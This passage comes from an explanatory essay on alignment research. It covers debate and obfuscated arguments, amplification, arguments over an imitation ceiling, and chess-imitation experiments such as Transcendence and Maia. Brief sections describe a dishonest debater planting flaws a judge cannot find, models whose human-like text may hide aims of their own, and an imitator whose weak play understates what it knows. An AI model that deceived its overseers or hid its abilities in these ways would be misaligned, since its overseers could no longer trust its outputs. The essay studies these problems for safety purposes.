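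Irving and colleagues described these results as analogies only and didn't expect practical learning methods to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem assumes judges who never make mistakes and debaters with unlimited computing power. It applies to problems that somebody can state in steps the judge can check, so it doesn't help with the function stored in one brain, where the judge lacks the necessary information. The researchers argued that above some threshold of judging ability, the AI's own capacity is practically the only limit, but they left open whether people are above that threshold.

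Later theory has reduced the judge's work. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), a debate can settle any problem in PSPACE/poly (PSPACE with a limited amount of extra advice for each question length) using O(log *n*) queries, where *n* is the length of the question. Doubling the length then adds only a fixed number of queries. This saves human time but doesn't make the debaters' task any easier.

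### How errors add up, and what voting can do

The theorem assumes a perfect judge, so it leaves out the problem of accumulating mistakes. If each step is 99 per cent reliable, a job of 1,000 dependent steps succeeds about 0.004 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004). Builders can improve on this by having five copies attempt every step and taking the majority answer. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 steps, and the job succeeds about 99 per cent of the time, with five times as much work.

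Copies of one model share blind spots, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. The table gives the chance of finishing all 1,000 steps correctly. "Shared" means all the copies make the same mistake at the same step.

| Tries at each step | All errors independent | One error in ten shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 3, majority wins | 74% | 29% | 0.004% |
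| 5, majority wins | 99% | 37% | 0.004% |

In the middle column, five copies get nearly all the benefit of voting, because even an unlimited number of voters would leave the figure at about 37 per cent. Irving and colleagues proposed a majority vote among randomly chosen human judges to counter belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. Different people at least have different beliefs. For copies of a single model, the equivalent would be differently trained models, or a verifier that doesn't make the same mistakes.

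### Arguments with flaws that nobody can find

Errors are harder to deal with when somebody plants them. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They named this the obfuscated arguments problem.

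Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know to be composite although nobody has published its factors. The honest debater shows that a reliable test finds the number composite. The dishonest one picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number. They doubted that this example would cause trouble in practice, since a judge could learn to distrust it, but they thought they could build less recognisable versions for all the physics questions they were studying.

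A dishonest debater can pick a relevant sub-claim that would have about a 50 per cent chance of being true if the answer were wrong, assert it, and repeat. If the answer is wrong and the sub-claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is 1 in 1,024. The debater therefore almost certainly gets to assume something false, without knowing which sub-claim it is. Honest arguments can look much the same. Two that Barnes and Christiano laid out each had around thirty parts, with less than half the argument written down. A judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a final detail to side with the honest debater.

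Barnes and Christiano concluded that amplification, like debate, might have an important quantitative limitation: if the debaters can do only a realistic amount of computing, people can essentially trust only conclusions that this much computing could verify. They added that experts are justified in being 90 per cent confident far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check at every step. Decomposition can lose what the expert knows from experience, which would make it hard for a team to match a better mind.

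*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial remedy. One debater, Alice, divides her claim into sub-claims, and the other, Bob, assigns a probability to each. Alice must then choose a probability she considers wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If Bob suspects a flaw, he no longer has to find it. He can assign low probabilities, and Alice loses unless she can show that a particular one is unreasonable. Bob needs only about as much computing power as Alice.

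The remedy works for honest arguments only if they are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims don't overturn the conclusion. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold is unstable in roughly this sense. If each step has a 99.99 per cent chance of holding, the whole chain holds 90 per cent of the time, but at 99 per cent per step it almost never does. The protocol rejects a true claim if Alice can't find a stable argument for it, so it gives up some ability for safety. Three of the paper's writers corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version by changing the definition of stability.

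### Whether alignment survives amplification

Yudkowsky argued that a larger system can be untrustworthy even if every member is honest and makes no mistakes. He returned to the example of people operating a Turing machine. However good they are, they can't ensure that the machine serves good ends, because they don't know whether it is using Hessian-free optimisation for good or evil.

Christiano replied that he had never relied on such a guarantee. In his view, a system becomes misaligned when something in it searches hard for results that people don't want. He hoped to start with weak agents that don't search this way, combine them without introducing such a search, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents can carry out a harmful search together, and that amplification is useful only if it adds ability without introducing a harmful search.

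A made-up case shows how a system can become more capable but less trustworthy. A person asks copies for plans and keeps the one that looks best. Suppose one plan in 10,000 has a serious flaw that she can't see and also looks better than any sound plan. If she reads ten plans, she has a 0.1 per cent chance of choosing a flawed one. With 10,000 plans the chance is 63 per cent, and with a million it is almost certain. Searching through more plans gets her one that she judges to be better, but it also makes her more likely to choose a dangerous one.

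Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano counted on getting an exact copy of a trustworthy person, which would have no hidden aims that the person lacks. Christiano relied on small steps. He had argued in 2017 that people could build an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 before they tried to build one with an IQ of 200, so the overseer would never be much less capable than the AI it oversaw. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* includes a safeguard of this kind, in which the person and the current model together inspect the model whenever its training target changes.

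Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's collaborators, guessed Yudkowsky would answer that even a dim aligned agent would need a learning method powerful enough to produce dangerous goals of its own. He guessed Yudkowsky would also say that somebody else would probably build an IQ-200 system directly while the careful team was still taking small steps.

### Verdicts on whether the step is easy

These researchers gave different verdicts partly because they were judging different things. The table includes Christiano's comments from a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan.

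| Who and when | Verdict | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2016 | Less tractable than his other research problems, and hard to guess how difficult | Ability that stays aligned |
| Christiano, 2017 | Breaking a question into pieces is relatively easy and can probably work with existing models | Raw ability |
| Yudkowsky, 2018 | Won't produce a powerful aligned AI unless its builders already have an aligned superintelligence | Ability that stays aligned |
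| Rohin Shah, on the 2019 repost | Fairly optimistic that a person with a long time to think could exceed current human performance | Raw ability |
| Christiano to Filan, 2021 | "Very easy" to pass people at searching for options, unclear how to pass them at predicting which are good | Raw ability for search, aligned ability for prediction |
| Evan Hubinger, 2021 | Amplifying a real person would very likely be safe and superhuman (through the number of copies), but amplifying an unverified imitation is clearly unsafe | Both |
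| Yudkowsky, 2021 | Accurate copies will come too late, and inaccurate ones doing vast amounts of work would kill people | Ability that stays aligned |

In 2016, Christiano thought capability amplification might turn out to be the whole of alignment in another form, and he advised most machine learning researchers to work on something else. This surprised a reader named Liam Donovan, who had expected amplification to be relatively tractable. Christiano did see two large advantages in the problem. Builders only have to improve on a slightly weaker policy, and the improved version is allowed to take far longer to run. He thought existing solutions might already be good enough.

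Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought that only one of these advantages was real. If builders could efficiently improve any weak policy, they could start from a network with random settings and repeat the process until they had solved the whole problem. So a weak starting point can't make the task easier, though a human starting point would be more useful. The extra time and computation seemed promising to him. He pointed out that Christiano needed the person's thinking to fit a particular structure as well as to last a long time.

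Hubinger, who wrote the overview of eleven proposals, was willing to trust HCH but not a system that merely behaves like it, because such a system might be pursuing some other goal that happens to produce the same behaviour during training. He believed some simple kinds of agent would imitate safely, if developers could find a way to train them. He also doubted that an amplified person would be fully competitive with other AI systems.

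By 2021 Christiano had come to think that decomposition has a definite limit. Search is trivial to divide up, because a large enough crowd can try many answers until somebody recognises a good one. But a question such as the height of the Eiffel Tower doesn't break into simpler questions, so somebody has to go and look. Training on data fills a network with such facts. In principle a crowd could study the same data, but amplification needs pieces that the AI can do itself, and an AI that can state the tower's height may not be able to work out how to find it. This is the troublesome version of the function stored in one brain, because a competing system trained directly on the data would have facts that the amplified system lacked.

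He was therefore working on an addition to amplification in which training produces a reference manual, scored by how well it helps people make predictions. He told Filan that this would fail in general if the manual had to be in ordinary text. For example, a network may have learned that a particular kind of curve in a photograph often belongs to a book. Somebody could describe that in words, but the description would be much longer than what the network stores and harder to find through training.

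## Arguments for and against a ceiling on imitation

Amplification would matter much less if ordinary training on human text already produced systems that think better than people. Builders could then collect more text, train a larger model and skip the amplification loop. Many people doubt that imitation can go this far, because they think an imitator cannot do better than those it imitates. If this ceiling on imitation exists, any further gain has to come from amplification, reward or some other addition to training.

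### Why progress might slow near human level

Nine months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Cotton-Barratt (2023) argued in *On the future of language models* that progress in base models should slow somewhere near the best human performance. A base model gets better at explaining physics by coming closer to what people write when they explain physics, and once it is close, that source of improvement runs out. Cotton-Barratt was answering a common argument that human ability is not a special point on the scale, so a system improving rapidly towards human level will probably pass it, as chess programs did. He thought this argument fails for base models because they improve by imitating people. He called it a mistake in principle to extend the trend from GPT-2 through GPT-3 to GPT-4 far beyond the best human performance.

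This view distinguishes three predictors. The first is an imaginary perfect source, which continues any text with exactly the frequencies of human writing. The second is less accurate, and is the best predictor that anyone could train on existing text with a large but realistic network. The third is an actual model, which is worse still, and which Cotton-Barratt compared to a drunk version of the second. Further training brings actual models closer to the second.

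The gap between the perfect source and the best trainable predictor can be large. In one of his examples, the task is to find the remainder when a 352-digit number is divided by a 219-digit one. The perfect source would usually be right, since people who write down such answers have mostly worked them out properly. The best trainable predictor would almost always be wrong if it had to answer immediately, because long division takes more steps than one pass through the network allows. A real model can therefore remain much less capable than the people it imitates.

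Cotton-Barratt applied the ceiling only to abilities that a model picks up from what people wrote, such as knowing the law or giving strategic advice. The training's ability to find patterns could go far beyond human level. One commenter supported this point with the example of a weather station. The same kind of network, trained on the station's readings, learns to predict the next reading, and its accuracy doesn't depend on how well people can predict it. The same is true for server logs and DNA sequences. Ordinary training data includes plenty of machine-generated text, so even a standard language model could be better than people in some areas.

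Another commenter went further, arguing that predicting human text, taken to its limit, gives superintelligence, and that the hard part is getting the ability out of the model. Cotton-Barratt replied that he meant progress would slow near human level, because the main cause of the gains would stop working and whatever replaced it would probably work more slowly. He had not meant that larger models would do nothing superhuman. Forecasting a slowdown is a much weaker claim than asserting a ceiling, and he had no measurement of how long the slowdown would last.

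The slowdown at the edge of what is known may affect all learners, not only imitators. In a separate debate, one participant suggested that people also learn most of what they know from other people, and that their progress slows when they run out of others to learn from. A physics student, for example, learns three centuries of results in a few years and may then need several more to add a new one.

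### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything on the internet. He argues that this task keeps getting harder past the level of the smartest person who wrote any of it. His main example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes.

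Suppose somebody picks two three-digit primes at random, 443 and 769, and writes "340667, 443, 769". The writer only has to multiply, but the predictor gets the product first and has to factor it. There are 143 three-digit primes, so a predictor that ignores the product can give each a probability of 1/143, for a loss of 4.96 on the first prime. A predictor that can factor the product can narrow the next number to 443 or 769, which reduces the loss to 0.69. The other prime then follows by division.

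With 300-digit primes, a model that ignores the product has a loss of about 684, and perfect factoring would still reduce that to 0.69. But the product of two such primes is nearly as long as RSA-2048, the number in Barnes and Christiano's example that nobody is known to have factored. To predict this list well, a model would need an ability that no writer on the internet has.

Yudkowsky gives several more cases. A hash function turns text into a short scrambled string, which is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can make a page that lists scrambled strings followed by the originals, but predicting the originals requires reversing the function. The results section of a scientific paper reports what researchers had to run an experiment to find out. News stories report events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen.

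A commenter attributed the difficulty of the prime list to the order in which text presents information. If a text records steps in the order they happened, a predictor of the next step has no reason to become better than the process that produced them. But writers often put the outcome first. Suppose a collection of chess games lists the winner of each game before the moves. Given a new heading that says White won, a good enough predictor would have to produce winning play for White. The commenter thought this could lead to superhuman play, and researchers have since measured some imitators that outperform the players they were trained to imitate. Another commenter objected that such a model would waste effort on modeling the psychology of Magnus Carlsen, the leading human player, while the chess program Stockfish devotes all its effort to finding good moves and would easily beat it. This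 is a strong point about efficiency, but it doesn't establish a ceiling.

The order of the text also determines when a perfect predictor would show its ability. If it wrote the prime list from the beginning, it would produce a product and then the matching factors, and nobody could tell its list from the human author's. To do something no person can do, it would need a user to type in a product whose factors nobody knew. Most of its output would look like ordinary human work, since that is what it learned to predict.

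### Whether training gets that far

We can't infer how capable a system will become from the fact that its training task has no upper limit. One critical commenter agreed with Yudkowsky that prediction has no cap at human level, but disputed his claim that the training task is harder than being a human. The commenter argued that brains also predict what their senses will report, and that this task has no upper limit either. For example, a friend of the commenter's had helped analyse data from the Large Hadron Collider, which required a human brain to predict the combined results of a vast number of particle collisions. People would also gain a lot by predicting lottery numbers, and some try, but we learn very little from this about what people can do.

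The commenter thought the useful question was how a system would use limited computing power. The way to predict a person's systematic mistakes with the least computation may be to go through the same faulty reasoning, in which case the predictor is still an imitator. Predicting random mistakes is not worth the computation. Yudkowsky had imagined a mind that could give a 20 per cent probability to the next nonsense word somebody makes up, but the commenter thought such a mind was so far beyond any real system that imagining it misleads people's intuitions.

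Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to rebut the idea that training on human text cannot make a system smarter than the text. He agreed that the model's task would not be harder than the human one if both were done perfectly. This leaves his essay with the sound but modest conclusion that nobody can infer a ceiling from the fact that people wrote the text.

Another reply in the discussion described a game of rock, paper, scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the code, which in one sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. A trained player that wins a third of its games, as it would by choosing moves at random, has learned nothing about codes.

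The 300-digit primes have the same problem. Gradient descent can only build on small improvements, and being slightly better at factoring doesn't help at all with a 600-digit number. The network would more likely memorise the list, if it appeared often enough, or put its capacity into easier text. When a commenter asked a GPT model of the time to hash a word, it produced a string with the right length and kind of characters that was otherwise nonsense.

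In other subjects, training can improve a model gradually. For example, a model that gets slightly better at judging which drug trials succeed will have a slightly lower loss on the results sections of papers. If imitators surpass people through prediction alone, they will probably do so in subjects like this, where partial skill lowers the loss and the text records outcomes.

A model can also predict text better than people do without being better at what people care about. In the text "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of", readers care whether the model predicts "Kenya" next, but training counts every word equally, including "rainy" and "capital". The commenter who gave this example thought that GPT-2 already beat people at predicting nearly all text except the small part they value, such as answers to mathematics tests. If so, a model can be far above human level at its training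 task and still reason worse than a schoolchild.

Replying to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* in April 2023, Christiano agreed that a predictor would become much smarter than a human in the limit. He proposed a test of whether a model does its best thinking in order to predict people, or thinks well because it predicts people. One can ask the model to predict how a news story will turn out, and then to predict what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the same story. If the imagined person's forecast is better, much of the model's ability comes from copying steps of human thought, which work for the model for the same reason they work for people.

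He thought models of that time would give mixed results. The models had picked up unspoken knowledge about news stories that people lack, which helps when a model answers directly, but copying human reasoning seemed the most useful approach for most valuable work. He also expected AI to transform the world well before it came near the limit Yudkowsky described, so the limit would not settle the matter.

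The imagined person might do better on this test only because writing out their reasoning gives the model many more passes through the network than a direct answer does. A fair comparison would have to allow for this extra computation. It would also have to use base models, because developers now use rewards to train chatbots to reason at length, so the chatbots' written reasoning is no longer only a copy of what people write.

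The answer matters for trust as well as ability. If a model reasons well by copying human steps, people can follow the steps and have some idea of how it will go wrong. If it has become clever in order to predict people, its human-sounding text comes from some other process, which may have aims of its own. Safety researchers disagree about whether models will become usefully superhuman before they change in this way. Some are encouraged because having a model imitate a problem-solver is a much easier way to get a problem solved than constructing a text that the model can predict only by solving the problem. Others argue that a faithful model of a human brain is so complicated that training will sooner find a different kind of system, which works out how people behave from what it knows about the world. Neither group could say how capable a model would be when it changed.

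### Copying a learner without its learning

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued for a different limit in March 2026. He accepted that a model can imitate what a person can do today, and that it may also imitate the same person after a month of studying category theory if its training text covers the subject. But he thought it could not imitate the process of learning, at least over the years people take to build up a field of knowledge that isn't in the text.

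Byrnes uses "learner" to mean a system with a way of choosing its next action and a rule for permanently changing itself so that later choices are better. One of his examples is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. It starts with random internal numbers, plays against itself, and adjusts the numbers after the games. A person who spends twenty years in a profession changes in a comparable way, and Byrnes points out that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old skip those years.

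A language model's internal numbers stay fixed after training. While people use it, only its context changes, meaning the text it is processing. To imitate a learner over a long period, the model would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes that it cannot make to itself. Byrnes granted that an ideal predictor could do this by considering every possible computer program as an explanation of its data, eventually finding the learner's own program and running it. No real computer can search like that, and the networks used for language models can represent far fewer possibilities. Byrnes accepted that a model can reproduce a few steps of learning within its context, perhaps a minute's worth for a group of human geniuses but not a century's.

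Byrnes illustrated this with linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. Suppose developers train a model on text with every trace of the subject removed, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail at difficult questions that go beyond the books. Each idea in the subject depends on earlier ones, and a human student spends weeks on the early chapters until they are familiar. The model has to work through the earlier ideas again for each word it produces, with only a fixed number of layers to do it in. He says nobody has run this experiment.

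An opponent replied that the model can write notes. The results from its last layers go into the notes, and its first layers read them when producing the next word, so its chain of reasoning can be any length. Training by reward might also teach the model to write explanations that suit it especially well. Byrnes answered that the notes only make the textbook longer, and that if no textbook could teach the model the subject in a single pass, its own notes couldn't either. The opponent still thought a good enough explanation might exist for some near-future model, but was less sure than before. The opponent added that AI research may need few new concepts, because the training text already covers the fields it draws on.

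Another reader objected that Byrnes had found a limit of one network design, not of imitation. The reader argued that the same network would have this limit however it was trained, and that a design with a lasting internal memory might avoid it. Byrnes thinks reward training can't teach a fixed network to keep learning either. This makes his argument less useful for showing that imitation in particular has a ceiling, but if he is right, it applies to more systems.

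### The AlphaZero snapshots

Byrnes had put a version of the argument in testable form in 2025, while discussing a plan by the researcher Cole Wyeth. Wyeth wanted to imitate people, give them safe kinds of help, distil the result and repeat. He relied on Cohen and Hutter's view that imitation is probably safe. Byrnes objected that the first distillation would be a huge step backwards, because it would replace people who can learn for years with copies that can't. If he is right, an imitator cannot stand in for the reasoner on long projects, and the bootstrapping argument assumes that it can.

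Byrnes's thought experiment uses Elo ratings, which measure chess strength. He would train AlphaZero by self-play until it reaches 2500, about grandmaster level, and then stop. He would train another network on snapshots of AlphaZero at every stage from 0 to 2500, then fix that network's weights and have it continue the improvement without practice games. Byrnes felt very strongly that it could not reach 3500. A player at 3500 would be far stronger than anything in the training data. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^2.5) per game, or about three points in every thousand games.

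Wyeth said that training a network to copy AlphaZero is easy, and that AlphaZero needs its elaborate methods only to start from nothing. Byrnes agreed that a single snapshot of AlphaZero is easy to copy, but said that AlphaZero needs the same methods to improve from 2500 to 3500 Elo.

The essayist Gwern Branwen replied that a language model could do AlphaZero's kind of search in text. A Go board has 361 points, so the model could write down a position, with an estimate of how good each move is, in a few hundred tokens. Fourteen promising moves with fourteen replies to each make 196 positions, which take about 142,000 tokens and fit in the context of a 2025 model. The model would use these positions to correct its estimates for the original one, then train on the corrected estimates. Byrnes did not particularly object, since his point was that something has to change the model's weights, and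 Gwern's design keeps changing them.

Wyeth at first said it was certainly false that pure imitation could pass the test. When Byrnes explained that he was including future methods of imitation, Wyeth said they could pass if the imitator had a chess simulator and could play about as many games as AlphaZero would. But this removes the condition that made the test hard, because each new game has a result, so the imitator would be learning from a verifier as well as from AlphaZero's history.

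Some researchers say they have already trained networks to learn, by having them imitate records of other learners. Byrnes is sceptical, and has suggested cutting off the records while the original learner is still improving, to see whether the network goes on to better scores than any it was shown. A commenter thought one published graph showed this, but then conceded that the network had probably seen later records in which the learner played well. Byrnes compared this to watching a friend take twenty tries to beat an opponent in a video game, and then winning on your own second try. You have learned how to beat that opponent, which is different from learning how to learn. The commenter also cited a network trained on many artificial tasks that could then handle new kinds of task, although it did no better than good programs trained directly for those tasks. That is some evidence against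 Byrnes, but it falls far short of the 1,000 points he asked for.

### Training loops outside the imitator

Byrnes warned against concluding that language models are stupid or can never lead to superintelligence. Developers can put a model inside a program that collects the model's work and trains it further. That counts as real learning by his definition, because the program keeps changing the model's weights. Bootstrapping is a loop of this kind, so his argument doesn't rule it out. His argument does mean that the learning has to come from the loop, because the imitator won't learn on its own.

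Byrnes also doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful new concepts and train those concepts into themselves. When a commenter pointed to a new system for mathematics as evidence that they might, he replied that the system relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, whereas people did mathematics for thousands of years without one. He did not argue further and said time would tell.

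After Byrnes published his 2026 argument, Wyeth suggested that imitation could guide the loop. Builders would start with a large family of learning programs and search for the one whose behaviour best matches a particular person's, including how that person learns. Byrnes asked why anyone would then need amplification, since a million copies of such a person at a hundred times normal speed could already do the necessary safety research. Wyeth answered that an imitation might not stay faithful for a thousand simulated years, because nobody has lived that long, and that people would eventually want a plan for exceeding human quality of thought. His proposal depends on a program that learns well over long periods, which Byrnes says is missing.

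A loop can also remove the reason for trusting the imitator, which is that it behaves like the people it learned from. Byrnes imagines a network that learns Pac-Man by imitating players who are kind to the ghosts. If its builders then train it to raise its score, it will soon stop being kind. Wyeth did not have a second goal like this in mind, but many developers add one.

### Three different ceilings

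A ceiling could apply to the training objective, to what training finds or to how people can use the finished system, and these are separate claims. Suppose a hospital trains a model on records that each contain a scan, a radiologist's opinion and sometimes the result of a later biopsy. The model predicts the opinions best by matching the radiologists, mistakes included, but it predicts the biopsy results best by being right, even where every radiologist was wrong. The objective therefore has a ceiling for opinions but not for biopsy results. Human writing contains plenty of both opinions and recorded outcomes, so Yudkowsky was right that the objective has no general ceiling.

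Whether the model learns to beat the radiologists depends on the size of the network, the number of biopsies and how gradually the skill can be learned. Cotton-Barratt's claim about a slowdown depends on the same factors, and it could hold for legal advice but fail for scans. Neither he nor his critics had an argument that would settle the question without experiments.

Even if the model has learned to see more than radiologists do, a user who asks for a radiologist's report will get an ordinary one, so the user has to ask for the biopsy result instead. Amplification, by contrast, gets better answers out of a model that is no better than one radiologist. Cotton-Barratt expected such gains from a form of bootstrapping in which the model improves its text by thinking for longer. He guessed that each round would cost between $100 million and $100 billion and might be worth years or decades of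 human progress, but stressed that both figures were very uncertain.

A model that imitates people may also become less reliable as its output gets longer. A commenter attributed to the AI researcher Yann LeCun the argument that every word a model writes takes it a little further from the human text it was trained on. In 2023, ChatGPT would sometimes write in a chess analysis that a queen had been captured when it hadn't, and then continue as though it had. Such slips would add up over a long text unless the model noticed and corrected them. People make such slips too, so the limit depends on how reliably the model catches its own. Byrnes's limit also concerns long use, and it applies as long as the model's weights stay fixed.

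Asking a predictor for work far beyond human ability is risky. The most likely author of such work might be an AI, possibly a hostile one, and a good predictor would then write what that AI would write. Some researchers who consider careful prompting the safest known way to use predictors therefore recommend asking for human work, and they expect this to yield abilities only slightly above the human level.

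## Experiments in which an imitator outplays the people it learned from

One direct way to test for an imitation ceiling is to train a model only on people below a known level of skill, add nothing else, and measure its performance. Chess suits this test because online players have ratings. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on games from the chess site Lichess. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, a second from those up to 1300, and a third from those up to 1500. These caps are low for Lichess, where the average rating is 1525 and only 5 per cent of players are below 1000, according to *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020).

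The models processed each game as plain text, one character at a time, without access to a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each record ended with the game's result, so nobody could prompt a model for winning play by putting "White won" at the start. To measure strength, the researchers had each model play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

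Zhang and colleagues call it "transcendence" when a model performs better than every expert whose data it learned from. Two of their three models did this, but only at low temperature, which makes a model pick its most probable choices more often.

### Why lowering the temperature helps

Suppose *k* experts supply the data, and each is equally likely to have supplied any given example. Write *fᵢ*(*y*|*x*) for the probability that expert *i* plays move *y* in position *x*. With unlimited data, the model that predicts best is the average of the experts:

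f̄(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ *fᵢ*(*y*|*x*).

Let *R* be the average reward a player earns. Under these assumptions, a perfect imitator f̄ at temperature 1 earns exactly the average of its experts' rewards, *R*(f̄) = (1/*k*) Σ *R*(*fᵢ*), so it can't outperform the best expert. This is a formal version of the imitation ceiling.

A second theorem shows that the model beats its best teacher at every temperature from zero up to some threshold if and only if always taking the most probable move beats that teacher.

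For example, take three players who each go wrong on a different third of positions. Each is right two thirds of the time. In any one position two of them play the right move and one doesn't, so the blend gives the right move a probability of 2/3. Temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 0.5 the probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 become 4/9 and 1/9 before rescaling, so the right move ends up with 0.8. At zero it gets 1. (The formula in Zhang and colleagues' theory applies the temperature slightly differently and would give 0.66 at τ = 0.5, but it also reaches 1 at zero.)

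| Where the three players go wrong | Share right at temperature 1 | At 0.5 | At 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each on a different third of positions | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1 |
| All on the same third | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Two of the three everywhere, with the same wrong move | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0 |

In the second row, all the players agree in every position, so the blend gives the right move a probability of either 1 or 0, and no temperature can change that. In the third row, the wrong move is more common, so lowering the temperature makes the right move even less likely, as majority voting does. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves this for majority voting.

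### The ratings the models reached

The researchers tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. At 0.001, the model with a cap of 1000 played at around 1450, and the model with a cap of 1300 played at around 1500. Neither passed its cap at higher temperatures. The model with a cap of 1500 didn't pass its cap at any temperature.

The effect is big for the first model, which learned from roughly the weakest twentieth of the site's players but played at close to the site's average level. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1450 can expect to score about 93 per cent against a player rated 1000.

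To see where the gain came from, the researchers analyzed 100 games this model played at temperature 0.001 against the weakest Stockfish level. They compared each of its moves with 100 moves sampled at temperature 1 in the same position, using Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Moves matching Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
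| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

The average gain of about two percentage points per move was concentrated in a few positions, some of which gained more than five points. That fits how weak players tend to lose, by playing reasonably until they make one decisive blunder. The model overtook the players it learned from mostly by avoiding their worst mistakes, and even at a temperature of 0.001 it missed Stockfish's first choice seven times in ten.

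Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity. They measured how much players' moves varied in positions with more than 100 recorded moves. The moves varied most in the games capped at 1000, less at 1300 and least at 1500. They interpret this to mean that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble an error-prone 2000-rated player, because 1500-rated players tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

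The explanation is plausible, but three datasets can't establish it because skill and diversity changed together. Common positions also come mainly from openings and endgames, while many blunders happen in between. Another possible explanation is that a network this small, playing from text alone, can't get much beyond 1500 whatever its teachers are like. Both successful models stopped at about that level, and the third failed there. Telling the two explanations apart would require varying diversity while holding skill fixed.

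The researchers also asked several language models questions about Wikipedia passages and got better answers at lower temperatures. But they didn't compare the models with the people who wrote the training text, so this result shows only that low temperature helps.

### Predicting people and beating them

Other researchers try to build chess programs that play like people. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's team trained nine networks called Maia, each on 12 million Lichess games between players in the same 100-point rating band, with bands from 1100 up to 1900. They scored a program by the share of positions in which it predicted the move the person played.

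Strong engines were poor at predicting human moves. Stockfish matched the human move 33 to 41 per cent of the time, and Leela, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, matched it at most 46 per cent of the time. Each Maia scored above 50 per cent on the players it predicted best. Weakening an engine didn't improve its predictions either. Lichess offers beginners versions of Stockfish that look fewer moves ahead, but of the versions tested, the strongest was the most accurate at almost every player level. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had Maia look ahead before choosing a move, which usually makes an engine stronger, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

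So playing chess well and predicting chess players well are different skills. But Maia also plays better than the people it predicts. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* gives the makers' explanation that playing the 1100 version is more like facing a committee of 1100-rated players than facing one of them, because their individual errors average out. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives that version a rating of 1487 in blitz (games of a few minutes), and Lichess has shown it at 1582 in slower games.

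That is a gain of roughly 400 points, close to the one Zhang and colleagues found, though this experiment used a different kind of network and human opponents. The two results are not fully independent, because Zhang and colleagues rated Stockfish by having it play the Maia bots. Part of the gain may also come from the fact that a program doesn't get tired or panic about the clock.

Imitators are usually scored by how often they match the human move, which hides this effect. The score rewards Maia for playing the most popular move, as a committee of players would by voting. Suppose that in some position 40 per cent of players choose one move, and 30, 20 and 10 per cent choose three others. A program that always plays the most popular move matches the human move 40 per cent of the time. One that copies the players' actual frequencies is a more faithful imitation, but it matches only 30 per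 cent of the time (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01). *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises the measure on similar grounds, because it misses the natural variability of human decisions.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to Zhang and colleagues' models of the same name) raised the score to 57.1 per cent with Maia-3, which *Matilda* (2026) calls the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. The same network design, trained on an engine's games against itself, added over 100 Elo points to Leela and helped it beat Stockfish in tournaments. The design can thus produce either a good mimic or one of the strongest players in the world, depending on the games it is trained on.

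In a related experiment, *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal state of an imitator that was playing badly. The imitator, Maia-2, is a single network that takes a rating as part of its input and predicts what a player of that rating would do. The researchers collected more than a million positions where Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. They then tested whether its internal state still registered 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. Simple classifiers could identify these concepts from the internal state with about 96 per cent accuracy, which hardly changed with the rating. When the researchers retrained only the last layer, which turns the internal state into a move, Maia-2's accuracy at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent.

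In this experiment, Maia-2 didn't surpass the strongest players it had learned from. Its training covered players at every level, including some rated above 2000, and the retraining used moves it already chose at its highest setting. The experiment does show that an imitator's weak play can understate what it has learned, which matters to anyone who trusts a system because it looks no better than a person. Jiao and colleagues caution that language models may work differently.

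### Three ways to pool what teachers know

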